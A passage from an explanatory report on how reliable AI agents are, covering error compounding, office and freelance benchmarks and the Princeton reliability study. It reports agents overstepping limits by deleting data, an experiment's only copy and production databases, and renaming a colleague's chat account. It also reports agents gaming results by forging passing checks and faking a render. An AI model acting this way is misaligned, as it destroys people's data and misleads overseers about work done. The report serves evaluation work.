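Ord also noticed that people seem to do better on long tasks than his model predicts. The human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. Twelve hours is eight times as long, so with a constant hazard rate their success rate on twelve-hour tasks would be one half to the eighth power, or about 0.4 percent. It was above 20 percent. People may be better at repairing earlier mistakes, but this group also mixed stronger and weaker workers, which would produce the same pattern.

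### Do errors come independently?

Ord could only see whether a run succeeded. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) looked inside 2,518 runs to find where agents went wrong. Of these, 1,851 came from TerminalBench, where agents do computer work by typing commands, 565 involved fixing problems in real software projects, and 102 involved analysing biological data. The software and terminal runs used models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, which are no longer the newest.

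Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. They counted a step as a mistake only if it was wrong given what the agent knew at the time and led away from a solution. For the software and terminal runs, the researchers also had labels for every later step.

These labels show that errors cluster. In software work, a step was wrong 3.0 percent of the time after a correct step and 40.4 percent of the time after a wrong one. In the terminal work, which the paper calls computer use, the figures were 5.3 and 58.1 percent. If errors were independent, the two figures in each pair would be the same.

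Rahman and colleagues conclude that errors spread from one step to the next. This probably happens often, since an agent that misdiagnoses a bug will then edit the wrong file. But errors would cluster somewhat even if none caused another. Suppose nine runs in ten have a 2 percent chance of error at every step, and the tenth, on a harder task, has a 45 percent chance. Overall, a step would be wrong about 4.5 percent of the time after a correct step and 33 percent after a wrong one, because most of the wrong steps come from the hard task.

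Whatever its cause, clustering makes p^n underestimate the share of runs with no errors when p is based on the average error rate. In the terminal runs, 10.9 percent of all steps were wrong, and the average run had 31 steps. If errors at that rate were independent, only about 3 percent of average-length runs would contain no wrong step. In fact, 55 percent of the runs contained none.

A run can also fail without a clear mistake or succeed despite one.

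| | Task solved | Task failed |
|---|---|---|
| Run with an identifiable first mistake | 343 | 783 |
| Run without one | 804 | 588 |

Under the formula, every run with a mistake should fail and every run without one should succeed. That is wrong for 931 of the 2,518 runs (37 percent). In 588, the agent failed although the annotators couldn't point to a single decisive error. Rahman and colleagues think these failures built up gradually from several weak decisions. In the other 343 runs, the agent made a mistake and still solved the task.

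### When can an agent recover?

Those 343 runs are 30.5 percent of the runs with an identifiable first mistake, but the rate varied widely by kind of work. After a first mistake, software agents solved the task 72 percent of the time and terminal agents 19 percent of the time.

While reasoning, the software agents overlooked the mistake in 76 percent of cases, so greater self-awareness doesn't explain why they did better. Rahman and colleagues credit the environment, where an agent can learn from a failing test or an error message that something is wrong, and from a passing test that the problem is fixed. The terminal agents usually noticed their mistakes but had less to help them find a fix.

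In both kinds of work, agents that acknowledged an error recovered about as often as agents that didn't, with a difference of no more than two percentage points. An agent may detect that its last command failed but be unable to work out what to do instead. Telling it to "double-check your work" therefore probably wouldn't solve the problem. *The Horizon Gap*, a survey by Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), similarly concludes that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by trying to correct it unless they have outside information to check it against.

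The explanation is plausible, but the comparison isn't a clean test of it. The software and terminal agents did different tasks, and errors in the terminal tasks may have been harder to recover from. Rahman and colleagues describe their findings about recovery as directional because the samples were smaller. A better experiment would give the same agent the same bugs with and without the tests.

If feedback does work this way, we can estimate its effect. An agent with a 1 percent error rate per step has a 37 percent chance of getting through 100 steps without a mistake. If tests catch nine errors in ten while the agent can still fix them, the rate of lasting errors falls to 0.1 percent per step and the chance of success rises to 90 percent. A harness that runs the tests after every edit can therefore help as much on a long task as a model that makes a tenth as many mistakes.

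This helps explain how agents can finish very large programming jobs. In July 2026, agents ported Bun, a program for running JavaScript, to the programming language Rust. The port covered 535,496 lines in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. Even if each line had only a one in 100,000 chance of containing an error that ruined the project, p^n would give the port about a 0.5 percent chance of success. The agents almost certainly made mistakes far more often than that, but most mistakes in a port don't have to be fatal.

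Porting a program to Rust is close to an ideal job for an agent because the old program shows what the new one should do. Rust's compiler rejects many kinds of faulty code and points to the line at fault. The same tests can often run on both versions, so a difference in the results reveals an error. Few business tasks come with a correct answer to copy. An agent negotiating with a supplier, for example, has no earlier version of the same negotiation to compare with.

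The port is also a single success, and a project that agents abandoned halfway would have attracted less attention. It disproves the claim that long tasks must fail, but it doesn't show how often projects of that size succeed.

### Can another model catch the mistakes?

If there is no test for the agent's work, a company might ask a second model to review it. Rahman and colleagues gave six leading models the records of failed runs and asked each to find the first mistake. The best result was 27 percent on the software runs and 32 percent on the terminal runs, so when a model named a step, it was usually the wrong one.

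The models were better at detecting whether a run had gone wrong at all. On software runs, GPT-5.5 caught 82 percent of the failures, but about two in five of its alarms were false. Claude Opus 4.6 raised fewer false alarms but caught only 32 percent of the failures. A company using such a reviewer would have to choose between wasting staff time on false alarms and missing most of the failures.

The researchers then trained a small model, Scout, to judge each step. They had agents attempt the same task several times and used Scout to pick the most promising attempt. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, this raised the success rate from 81.8 to 90.2 percent, eliminating almost half of the failures. The gain on a standard set of software problems was much smaller, from 75.6 to 78.0 percent, perhaps because most of Scout's training examples came from terminal work.

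This method only works when the other attempts can be thrown away. An agent can try five versions of a bug fix in separate sandboxes and keep the best one. The method wouldn't work for emailing a customer, who would receive all five versions, or for cleaning up a live database, where each attempt would change the data. Scout might still be useful during a single run if it could stop the agent soon after a mistake, which the researchers suggest but did not test.

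### A solved task can still be a disaster

The formula counts a run as a success if the agent completes the task, as do most tests of agents. Rahman and colleagues checked what else the agents did by searching for potentially unsafe actions and having a language model judge each one in the context of the whole run.

In one run, an agent was building a software project when the disk filled up. It made room by deleting the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The agent then finished the build, and the test recorded a success. The PocketOS agent had similarly deleted a volume to get past a login problem.

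The main judge found 65 unsafe actions, mostly overwritten files, deleted data and destroyed databases. None was necessary for the task, and three-quarters were irreversible. In 97 percent of cases, the agent hadn't acknowledged any risk. The human annotators had labelled more than half of these steps as correct, since deleting a folder to free up space, for example, can help finish a build.

Between 3 and 14 of the runs scored as solved (about 0.3 to 1.2 percent) contained an irreversible, destructive action, depending on which of two models judged them. The range is wide, and the agents were working in test environments where the files had no real owner. Still, a company that runs an agent a thousand times a week would want to know whether to expect three such incidents or twelve, and it could not learn this from the agent's success rate.

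Reading the runs also showed that some agents had faked a result, for example by forging a passing check. An outcome score can count these runs as successes too, so the measured success rate can overstate how often agents actually did the work.

### Does success fall faster than the formula predicts?

Some researchers think that p^n overestimates agents even on plain task success. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) tested ten openly available models on 396 tasks that would take a person between five minutes and more than two hours. The average success rate fell from 76 percent on the shortest tasks to 52 percent on the longest. They concluded that success declines faster than the formula predicts. For example, the formula predicted that Qwen3 30B would succeed on 33 percent of the 30-to-120-minute tasks, but the model succeeded on only 22 percent.

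Their full results don't support such a general claim. Eight of the ten models did better on those tasks than the same calculation predicts. Mistral 24B, for example, should have fallen to about 30 percent but scored 63. The calculation also favors their claim, since it treats these tasks as only four times as long as the five-minute ones.

The most useful finding is that task length affects some kinds of work much more than others. Average programming scores, which gave credit for partly finished tasks, fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest. Document-processing scores fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Some document tasks that take a person 45 minutes need only four to eight actions from an agent, because it can read a long file in one go. The time a person needs is therefore a poor guide to how many chances an agent has to fail at that kind of work.

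Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, controlled the number of steps directly. In the test closest to real agent work, a model had to follow a hidden chain, inspecting each link to find the next. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time with two or four steps and 87 percent of the time with eight. From the eight-step result, the formula predicts about 76 percent success with 16 steps, but the model managed only 13 percent. Across the study's longer runs, average accuracy per step fell from 58 percent in the first third to 44 percent in the last.

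This is better evidence of an accelerating decline, though it comes from artificial tasks and models that were already old, such as Claude 3 Haiku. Each success rate for the chain task also seems to come from only about 15 runs. In 21 percent of the study's runs, the model at least once produced output that the software couldn't read as a valid action, which a better harness might fix. Mittal's forecast of 24 percent success after 100 steps doesn't follow from the study's formula, which gives practically zero at the stated average of 61 percent per step.

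In one of Mittal's comparisons, success fell more steeply with task length when the models had a shortened history than when they had the full conversation. Summer Yue blamed her lost emails on compaction, which also shortens an agent's history.

Longer tasks can also require abilities that short ones don't test. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) collected more than 3,100 runs on web, operating-system, database and robot tasks, lengthening the tasks in a controlled way. As the tasks grew longer, planning and memory errors came to dominate. In one example, a robot agent reliably moves a single block but fails completely when it must make three moves in sequence. A per-step success rate measured on single moves would predict this result poorly, because it doesn't measure whether the agent can put the moves in the right order.

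### Which way is the formula wrong?

Whether small errors add up to near-certain failure depends on the job. If an agent succeeds at 99 percent of steps, the formula gives it a 37 percent chance of finishing a 100-step job, whether that job is fixing a bug in a sandbox or cleaning up live customer records. That is probably too low for the bug fix, since tests will expose many of the errors and the agent can undo them. For the clean-up, it may well be too high. The agent may get no sign that it has merged two customers with the same name, and it may build on that mistake for the rest of the run. If the 99 percent figure came from short tests, it also doesn't account for the difficulty of keeping track of a long job.

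The number of irreversible steps matters more to a decision about permissions than the total number of steps. The PocketOS agent deleted the production database with one wrong command. In Anthropic's sample, 0.8 percent of actions were irreversible, and at that rate a 100-step run contains 0.8 of them on average. If an agent gets 99 percent of those actions right, about eight runs in 1,000 will include an irreversible mistake. A company that does 50 such runs a day should expect one of these mistakes every two or three days.

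That estimate assumes the agent is as careful with irreversible actions late in a run as at the start. Rahman and colleagues found that many of the unsafe actions came late in long runs, when the agent was running out of room and deleted things to keep going. A company can reduce this risk without a better model by reserving deletion for its staff and letting the agent do the other 99 steps.

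## How do agents do on tests of office and computer work?

A company can't use a formula to predict how often an agent will fail at the company's kind of work, so people on both sides also cite benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with fixed scoring rules. Probably the best-known result, that agents fail at 70 percent of office tasks, comes from a test that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere first published in December 2024.

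*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tested agents in an imaginary software firm with working internal websites for code, documents, project tracking and chat. A language model played the agent's colleagues. The 175 tasks covered programming, project management, finance, human resources and administration. Each task had several checkpoints, and the agent had to pass all of them to complete it.

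The best agent, running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3 percent of the tasks, and headlines reported the 69.7 percent it didn't complete. These figures come from a later revision of the paper, since Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't exist when the first version appeared in December 2024. On the older version of the harness, the best agent completed 24 percent.

Xu and colleagues also calculated a score that gives half its weight to full completion and half to the share of checkpoint points the agent earned. Gemini scored 39.3 percent. Combined with its full-completion rate, this implies that it earned about 48 percent of all the points, and about 26 percent of the points on tasks it failed. The "70 percent failure" therefore includes a good deal of partly finished work.

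The result was good evidence that an agent couldn't run an office unattended in early 2025. It doesn't show how far agents were behind people, because the researchers couldn't afford to have professionals attempt the same tasks. Agents did better at programming than at administrative and financial tasks that many people would find easier, such as collecting information from colleagues and entering it in a spreadsheet. The researchers suspect this is because AI developers concentrate on coding and companies keep their office records private.

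A reliable current score is harder to find. AnotherWrapper's *The Agent Company* (2026), a page on a site that ranks models, lists DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp first at 52.4 percent, but that figure needs confirmation. The next two are older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the ranking doesn't show how well the best agents of late 2026 perform.

### When the customer leaves something out

Most of the tasks in that test were clear from the start, but customers often forget to mention things. *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) tested how well agents handle such omissions. The researchers, who work at Salesforce, filled a copy of its customer-management software with invented records for two companies. The agents had 19 kinds of task, such as sending a support case to the right team or spotting an invalid product combination in a price quote.

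The leading models succeeded about 58 percent of the time when the agent got all the information at once. Success fell to about 35 percent when a simulated user revealed the details gradually and the agent had to ask follow-up questions. Some of that drop may come from the simulated users, since a language model playing a customer can be confusing in ways a real customer isn't. But the drop fits the evidence that Claude Code rarely asks for clarification in real coding sessions.

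The finding is more credible because it comes from Salesforce, whose chief executive had been so optimistic about agents. But it describes models from the first half of 2025 and earlier, and performance varied widely by task. The best agents scored above 83 percent on tasks that required following a set business process. A model with a poor overall score could have worked well for a company that only wanted an agent to route support cases.

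In one bookkeeping test, models' errors grew over time. Penrose's AccountingBench gave models a year of financial data from a real software company and compared their books with a human accountant's. After the first month, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1 percent of the accountant's. By the end, they were more than 15 percent off, or about half a million dollars, according to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)*.

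Marcus cited this test when he called agents a dud, and it supports the argument from compounding errors. Each month's accounts start from the previous month's balances, so a mistake stays in the books until somebody corrects it. If every month added an error of 1 percent in the same direction, the books would be about 12 percent off after a year. Most of the gap could come from small uncorrected errors, although Penrose also described the models' behaviour as erratic. An accountant who corrected the books every month would stop the errors from carrying over.

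Bacudo (2026), in *GPT-5.4 tops AI accounting test but errors remain high*, reports that GPT-5.4 reached 77.3 percent accuracy on a newer accounting test by the software vendor DualEntry. That test had 101 tasks, such as reconciling bank records and creating journal entries, so the score doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 could keep one company's books accurate for twelve months.

### Freelance projects: from 2.5 to 41.3 percent

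The Remote Labor Index shows how quickly a score can go out of date. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), from the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, collected 240 projects that professionals had already completed, mostly through the freelance site Upwork. One project was to redesign an engagement ring around a different stone, and another was to animate an advertisement for a tree-care firm. The typical project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

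An agent gets the client's brief and files. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. At launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects, equivalent to six out of 240. United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* reported that agents "fail at 97% of real remote work tasks".

That description fit the launch result but was soon out of date. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, which Import AI (2026) reported as 16.1 percent from the first version of the results. On November 10, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 41.3 percent, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 was second with 21.3 percent, so the top score would be about half as high without Claude Fable 5.2.

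Even specialists' pages can be out of date. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* still described current scores as "in the low single-digit percentages" on November 18, eight days after that ranking. Anyone relying on this page alone would underestimate the best agent's score by a factor of ten or more.

The agents' setup improved along with the models. At launch, each agent could spend up to $30 per project, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. For the July results, the researchers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 and work for up to 24 hours, gave the agents more than 30 professional programs, and had a second agent criticise each piece of work before submission (Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*). The comparison is fair to a customer, who can also buy a better setup, but we can't tell from it how much of the improvement came from the models.

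According to Welingelichte Kringen, the Center for AI Safety wrote after the November result that the score doubles every three months and that AI may soon do all remote work faster and more cheaply than people. The newspaper pointed out that this was a forecast and that the doubling has to end because no score can exceed 100 percent. Two more doublings from 41.3 percent would pass that limit.

The Center for AI Safety found no decline in agents' success on the index's freelance projects as the work took people longer. This conflicts with METR's time horizons and Ord's half-life model, which both assume that agents are less likely to complete longer tasks. Agents could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but couldn't transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly. A company therefore can't assume that an agent will be reliable if it's given only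 short jobs.

### One agent, two very different scores

Some tests give credit for partly finished work, and others don't. Suppose an agent has to complete ten expense reports with five entries each, and it gets one entry wrong in every report. It scores 80 percent if the test counts correct entries, but zero if it counts only fully correct reports. Both scores are accurate, and people can quote whichever supports their argument.

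*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) is a harder successor to OSWorld, the test Anthropic used when it launched computer use. Its 108 tasks take an agent more than 250 steps on average, up from fewer than 30 in the original, and most require moving information between programs. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. At release, the best agent fully completed 20.6 percent of the tasks.

An agent can get nearly every step right and still score this low. Under the p^n formula, an agent that completes 20.6 percent of 250-step tasks gets each step right about 99.4 percent of the time. Partial credit for completed steps would give the same agent a much higher score.

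On Agents' Last Exam, a recent model's pass rate can be far below its average score. The benchmark's tasks come from professionals in many fields and use real software inside a sandbox, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026). On the ranking in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, the leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, passed 45.9 percent of 122 tasks but averaged 77.4 percent. Comparing that 77.4 with OSWorld 2.0's 20.6 would wrongly suggest enormous progress, because the two figures come from different tasks and scoring rules.

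### How can a test be unfair?

Some scores are too low because of problems with the test setup. In TheAgentCompany, the document site showed a welcome message that users could close by clicking an "x". Agents with a text-based browser got stuck there, while agents that could see the page had less trouble. A company with this problem would change the browser, and the same model would get further.

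Scoring rules can also reject good work. For some written answers, Huang and colleagues measured how many words the agent's answer shared with a reference answer. If the reference is "The warranty lasts two years", the correct answer "You're covered for 24 months" scores zero, while the wrong answer "The warranty lasts three years" scores 80 percent.

The Remote Labor Index may be too strict in a different way. It compares each agent's work with a professional's finished work. A second freelancer given the same brief would presumably fall short on some projects too, so 100 percent isn't a realistic human score.

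Other defects in the tests make agents look better than they are. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge to replace its expensive human evaluators, and the judge worked well on the older models used to calibrate it. But it accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted only 6.25 percent. People had therefore rejected at least 65 percent of the projects the judge accepted.

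In one project, a client wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model, then used an image generator to produce an attractive picture that didn't come from the model. A judge could notice this only by opening the 3D file, and agents are still bad at using 3D software. Even so, the automated judge ranked the AI models in roughly the right order, so it could help developers compare them.

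A better score can also come from better tools. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) reports results on OSWorld 2.0 for an agent that could type commands as well as click, whereas most of the official baselines could only use the screen. The same model, qwen3.7-plus, ran the agent, the test's evaluator and its simulated user, so the evaluator might miss the agent's mistakes.

### Does a failed task do any damage?

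Most of the failures in these tests would have been harmless, though critics sometimes cite a 70 percent failure rate as if agents would cause harm that often. In one run of TheAgentCompany, an agent asked a colleague named Alex whom it should introduce itself to next. Alex suggested Chen Xinyi, but the agent treated the task as finished without contacting her, which in a real office would have meant a missed introduction.

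Another agent couldn't find the person it needed to question on the company's chat system, so it renamed a different user to match. In a real company, this could have sent confidential messages to the wrong employee. A success rate counts both this and the missed introduction as failures, but only the renaming is a good reason to restrict the agent's permissions.

The failures on the Remote Labor Index were mostly harmless, in that a client would reject the work and lose some time. Scale Labs found amateurish quality in 45.6 percent of the failed projects and missing or unfinished work in 35.7 percent. Others had corrupt files, or drawings of a house whose design changed from one view to the next.

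This depends on somebody checking the work. Accounts that are off by half a million dollars do little harm as a draft for an accountant to review, but they could do a great deal if the agent also had permission to file the company's taxes. The rate of harm can even exceed the failure rate, because an agent can do damage and still pass a test. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, one agent passed after deleting the only copy of an experiment.

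### Does a pass justify live access?

Passing a test shows that an agent can do the test's tasks in the test's environment. It is weaker evidence of how the agent will do on live systems, because tests often leave out the situations where permissions matter most.

In CRMArena-Pro, agents could search records and reply to the user, but they had no tool for changing or deleting anything. They could still reveal confidential information, and the researchers tested this with requests for other customers' personal details, internal company figures and confidential procedures that the agents should have refused. The agents showed almost no awareness that the information was confidential. Instructions to protect it helped, but often made the agents worse at their ordinary tasks.

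Huang and colleagues scored confidentiality separately, so an agent could score perfectly on the ordinary tasks and still give one customer's order history to another. The confidentiality result is more worrying than the commonly quoted 35 percent for a company deciding whether to connect an agent to its customer records.

The Remote Labor Index leaves out even more. It excludes jobs that require talking to the client. It also excludes back-end development, which includes work on an app's databases and servers, because evaluators can't easily judge it on the index's web platform. The agents at Replit and PocketOS destroyed databases while doing this kind of work. An agent could therefore succeed on every project in the index without facing the choice those agents got wrong.

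Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect agents to become more useful in practice as scores on the index and similar tests rise. But they warn that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even high scores wouldn't mean that agents could take over whole digital professions. Much of the difficulty of a real job is working out what the task is and who has to agree to it. Some OSWorld 2.0 tasks require the agent to get information or authorisation from a user, but the user is simulated, so no real person bears the consequences of saying yes.

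Research is an extreme example of a poorly defined job. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues took two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave agents each paper's central question, six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question, and the papers' original authors rejected both results.

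Two papers are a small sample, and researchers who have already answered a question may judge someone else's approach harshly. Still, these agents would have scored very well on a test that checked only whether the code ran. A refund agent could also score well on that kind of test if it processed every request without an error message but paid the wrong customers.

A company can get more relevant evidence from its own work. It could run last month's refund requests through the agent on a staging copy of its systems, with the tools and permissions the agent would have in production. Staff could count the dollars the agent paid out wrongly and the records it changed without a reason. They should also run each request several times, as the customer-service test τ-bench does, because an agent may handle a request correctly once and get it wrong the next time.

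## Do more capable agents also become more reliable?

An agent's average success rate doesn't show whether it always fails on the same requests, which staff could take over, or might fail on any of them. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this difference in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, the study behind the Princeton researchers' advice to keep agents in a sandbox until they pass a reliability threshold. The final version, which appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning, covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the newest. Its main conclusion is still that accuracy has improved much faster than reliability.

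### Solving a task once or every time

Researchers write pass@k for the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k for the probability that all k succeed. If an agent has a 90 percent chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, pass@5 is 1 − 0.1^5, or 99.999 percent, while pass^5 is 0.9^5, or 59 percent. Pass@5 matters to a programmer who can test five versions of a bug fix and keep the best one, but an airline with five customers who send the same request cares about pass^5, because each customer gets only one attempt.

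Capability and reliability can rank agents differently. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave seven recent models five attempts at each of 100 programming tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once on 47 tasks and on all five attempts on 9. The corresponding figures for GPT-6 Astra were 36 and 15. Opus could therefore do more of the tasks, but Astra was more dependable on the ones it could do. Their average scores, which include partial credit, were 67.3 and 63.7 percent, too close to separate statistically. The researchers work for Toptal, whose network of engineers wrote the tasks. They selected tasks that are hard for current models, so the gap between solving a task once and solving it every time is probably smaller on routine work.

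### How the Princeton study worked

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton used two existing tests. In GAIA, an agent answers questions by searching the web, reading files or running code, and a grader compares its short answers with a key. They used 165 of these questions. In τ-bench, the agent provides customer service to a simulated customer and can change bookings or issue refunds. It passes a task if the database ends up in the correct state. Another team had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton team used only the other 26.

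They borrowed four aspects of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and split them into twelve measures.

| Dimension | What it asks | How the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the same task get the same result? | Five runs of each task under the same conditions |
| Robustness | Does the agent cope when conditions change? | Reworded instructions, failing tools and altered data formats |
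| Predictability | Does the agent know when it is likely to be wrong? | The agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing |
| Safety | How often does it break a rule, and how badly? | A language model reads the record of the run |

Each task's outcome consistency score is (2p − 1)^2, where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in all five of its runs scores 1, while four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. An agent that fails all five also scores 1, since its user knows what to expect. The researchers average these scores over all the tasks. They also measure whether the agent takes similar actions each time, in a similar order and at a similar cost.

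The preprint used a different formula for consistency, which mistakenly gave a task a score of zero unless all five runs had the same result. Four successes out of five therefore counted the same as three, and the preprint's consistency scores of 30 to 75 percent were just the shares of tasks on which all five runs agreed. Four readers noticed the problem, and the researchers explain the correction on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where the scores now run from 0.55 to 0.87.

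The old numbers are still in circulation. The 73 percent consistency score that Kahn reported for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from the old formula. The researchers also drew on the preprint in Princeton University's *RFC AI Agent Security*, their response to a US government request for information. Their general point that agents behave inconsistently still holds after the correction, but the preprint overstated the inconsistency.

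### What improved and what didn't

Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability rose only slightly. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and very small on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that consistent behaviour is easier with τ-bench's fixed set of airline tools than on the open web, which GAIA tasks often require.

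Consistency improved little. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. The amount of computing they used on the same task also varied widely, especially on GAIA. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to attempt a task. Mittal found that larger open models got more individual steps right, but the correlation was weak (0.36), so size accounted for about 13 percent of the variation.

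Most agents coped well with failing tools and altered data formats. But the failing-tools test was fairly gentle. The researchers' software made 20 percent of calls fail, but according to the published pseudocode it then retried each one up to three times, with a 30, 50 and then 70 percent chance of recovery. Only about 2 percent of calls would have ended in a lasting error, so a near-perfect score is weak evidence that an agent can handle a serious outage.

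Rewording the instructions caused more trouble. GPT-4o rewrote them to imitate the way people type, for example "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?" Some agents did noticeably worse, particularly on GAIA. This matters for permissions because customers don't all phrase a request the same way. But the reworded versions weren't always equivalent. Another version of the Eiffel Tower question asks for the population of Paris, which gives away part of the answer, so some of the differences in score may come from changes to the task.

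Predictability improved in one respect, calibration. Newer models' stated confidence is closer to their actual success rate. Claude models were the best calibrated, though most agents remained badly overconfident on τ-bench.

Agents made less progress in telling their successes from their failures. On τ-bench, newer models were somewhat better at this, but only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 would have helped an airline much in deciding which cases to send to staff. On GAIA, newer models showed no clear improvement, and some of the latest did worse than earlier ones.

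An agent can become better calibrated by becoming more accurate, without getting better at recognizing its own mistakes. Suppose it reports 90 percent confidence after every task. At 30 percent accuracy it is far too confident, but at 80 percent it is nearly right. That change in accuracy would raise its Brier score, the study's overall measure of predictability, from 0.43 to 0.83. The scores on the tracker cover almost exactly that range. Higher accuracy probably explains some of the improvement in predictability, but it can't explain all of it, because models also changed how much confidence they expressed, and Opus 4.7 was even underconfident on GAIA.

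Safety improved most clearly. The researchers checked whether the τ-bench agents changed bookings without permission, charged or refunded the wrong amount, skipped identity checks or let customers talk them out of following a policy. Recent models broke these rules much less often. On the tracker, the least accurate agent violated a rule in about a third of its tasks, while the four most accurate did so in 1 to 6 percent. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation, and severe violations were rare.

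This is good news for companies that want to give agents real permissions, but the test was too small to rule out rare severe violations. Each agent completes 130 runs, five on each of 26 tasks. Even if none of those runs had a severe violation, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 2.3 percent. At that rate, a company with 200 refund requests a day would see four or five severe violations daily.

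The safety score also weights a disaster only four times as heavily as a minor violation (1 versus 0.25). An agent could improve its average by making fewer small mistakes while deleting databases just as often. The researchers leave safety out of the overall reliability score because averaging would hide rare catastrophes. But an agent with an excellent overall score could then still be too dangerous to trust with a production database, so a company would have to look at the safety results separately.

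### How large is the gap?

The size of the gap depends on how one measures it. Between the lowest-ranked and highest-ranked agents on the tracker, accuracy rises 58 points, from 16.7 to 74.6 percent, but the reliability score rises only 18 points, from 0.69 to 0.87. However, the reliability score includes measures on which almost every agent does well, such as coping with tool failures, so even a poor agent scores near 0.7 and has little room to improve.

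The gap looks much smaller if we measure each improvement as a share of the room left for improvement. Between those two agents, the failure rate falls by 70 percent, and the distance from a perfect reliability score falls by 58 percent. Rabanser and colleagues also use proportions when they say that each tenfold cut in unreliability should be about as hard as the last. Measured this way, reliability still lags, but by less than it appears to in their charts.

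Weak agents can also score well on consistency by failing every time. On the tracker, the agent with 16.7 percent accuracy scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, while one with 50.3 percent accuracy scores 0.55. The four most accurate agents score between 0.81 and 0.87. If an agent goes from always failing a task to always completing it, it becomes much more useful, but its consistency score doesn't change. The number of tasks an agent can be counted on to complete can therefore grow a lot while its consistency score rises slowly.

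The researchers also ran older and newer models differently. Where they could, they turned off the setting that adds randomness to a model's choices. Users can't change this setting on reasoning models, which include several of the newest, so the researchers ran those models with the default. This may have made newer models look less consistent than they would have under the same conditions.

The measured speed of improvement on each test changed between versions of the study. Kahn reported from the preprint that reliability improved half as fast as accuracy on the general test and one-seventh as fast on the customer-service test. In the final version, the customer-service test shows the greater progress. New models, the corrected formula and repairs to GAIA may all have contributed to the change. Before the repairs, agents could find GAIA's answers in a file on the test machine or on websites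 that hosted copies. The broad conclusion held up, but the precise ratio between the rates of improvement in reliability and accuracy hasn't been stable.

*AI's Reliability Gap*, an essay that praises the study, argues that AI is unreliable now and will remain so for a long time. The study is decent evidence that agents are unreliable now, but much weaker evidence about the future, because its two-year trend depends on choices like these.

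### Can two tests represent real work?

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two tests cover only a small part of what agents do. An outside review published by PREreview adds that neither represents fields such as medicine or law, where mistakes can be especially harmful. The reviewer also questions giving the measures equal weight. A bank would presumably care more about wrong payments than about variations in computing costs, and if two measures tend to rise together, the overall score counts the same improvement twice. The researchers reply that companies should choose the measures that matter for their own work.

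The preprint already included about 500 runs of the two benchmarks, so Khanal and colleagues go too far in dismissing it as theoretical and lacking "empirical validation at scale". But 26 airline tasks are too few to reveal much about rare failures or other kinds of customer service.

*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) tested 16 models under harsher conditions than the Princeton study did, comparing ordinary tasks with versions that had added hazards. The five models that did best on the ordinary tasks fell from 92.9 to 46.3 percent when hazards were added. The Princeton method, which divides accuracy under changed conditions by ordinary accuracy, would give them a robustness score of about 0.5. The high robustness scores in the Princeton study may therefore reflect mild disruptions more than robust agents.

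The hazards study attributes most of this decline to lost capability. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 93 percent of tasks on a single attempt without hazards, but only 44 percent in at least one of four attempts with them. All 13 models given four attempts lost more tasks entirely than to inconsistency. This challenges the idea that capable agents mainly need to become more consistent. On many of the harder tasks, letting the agent try again wouldn't fix the problem.

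The disagreement is partly about definitions. Rabanser and colleagues would call the decline a failure of robustness, and therefore of reliability, whereas the hazards study counts a task the agent never solves as beyond its capability. Either way, a company that tested the agent only under good conditions would overestimate its performance on live systems.

### Does the harness make the difference?

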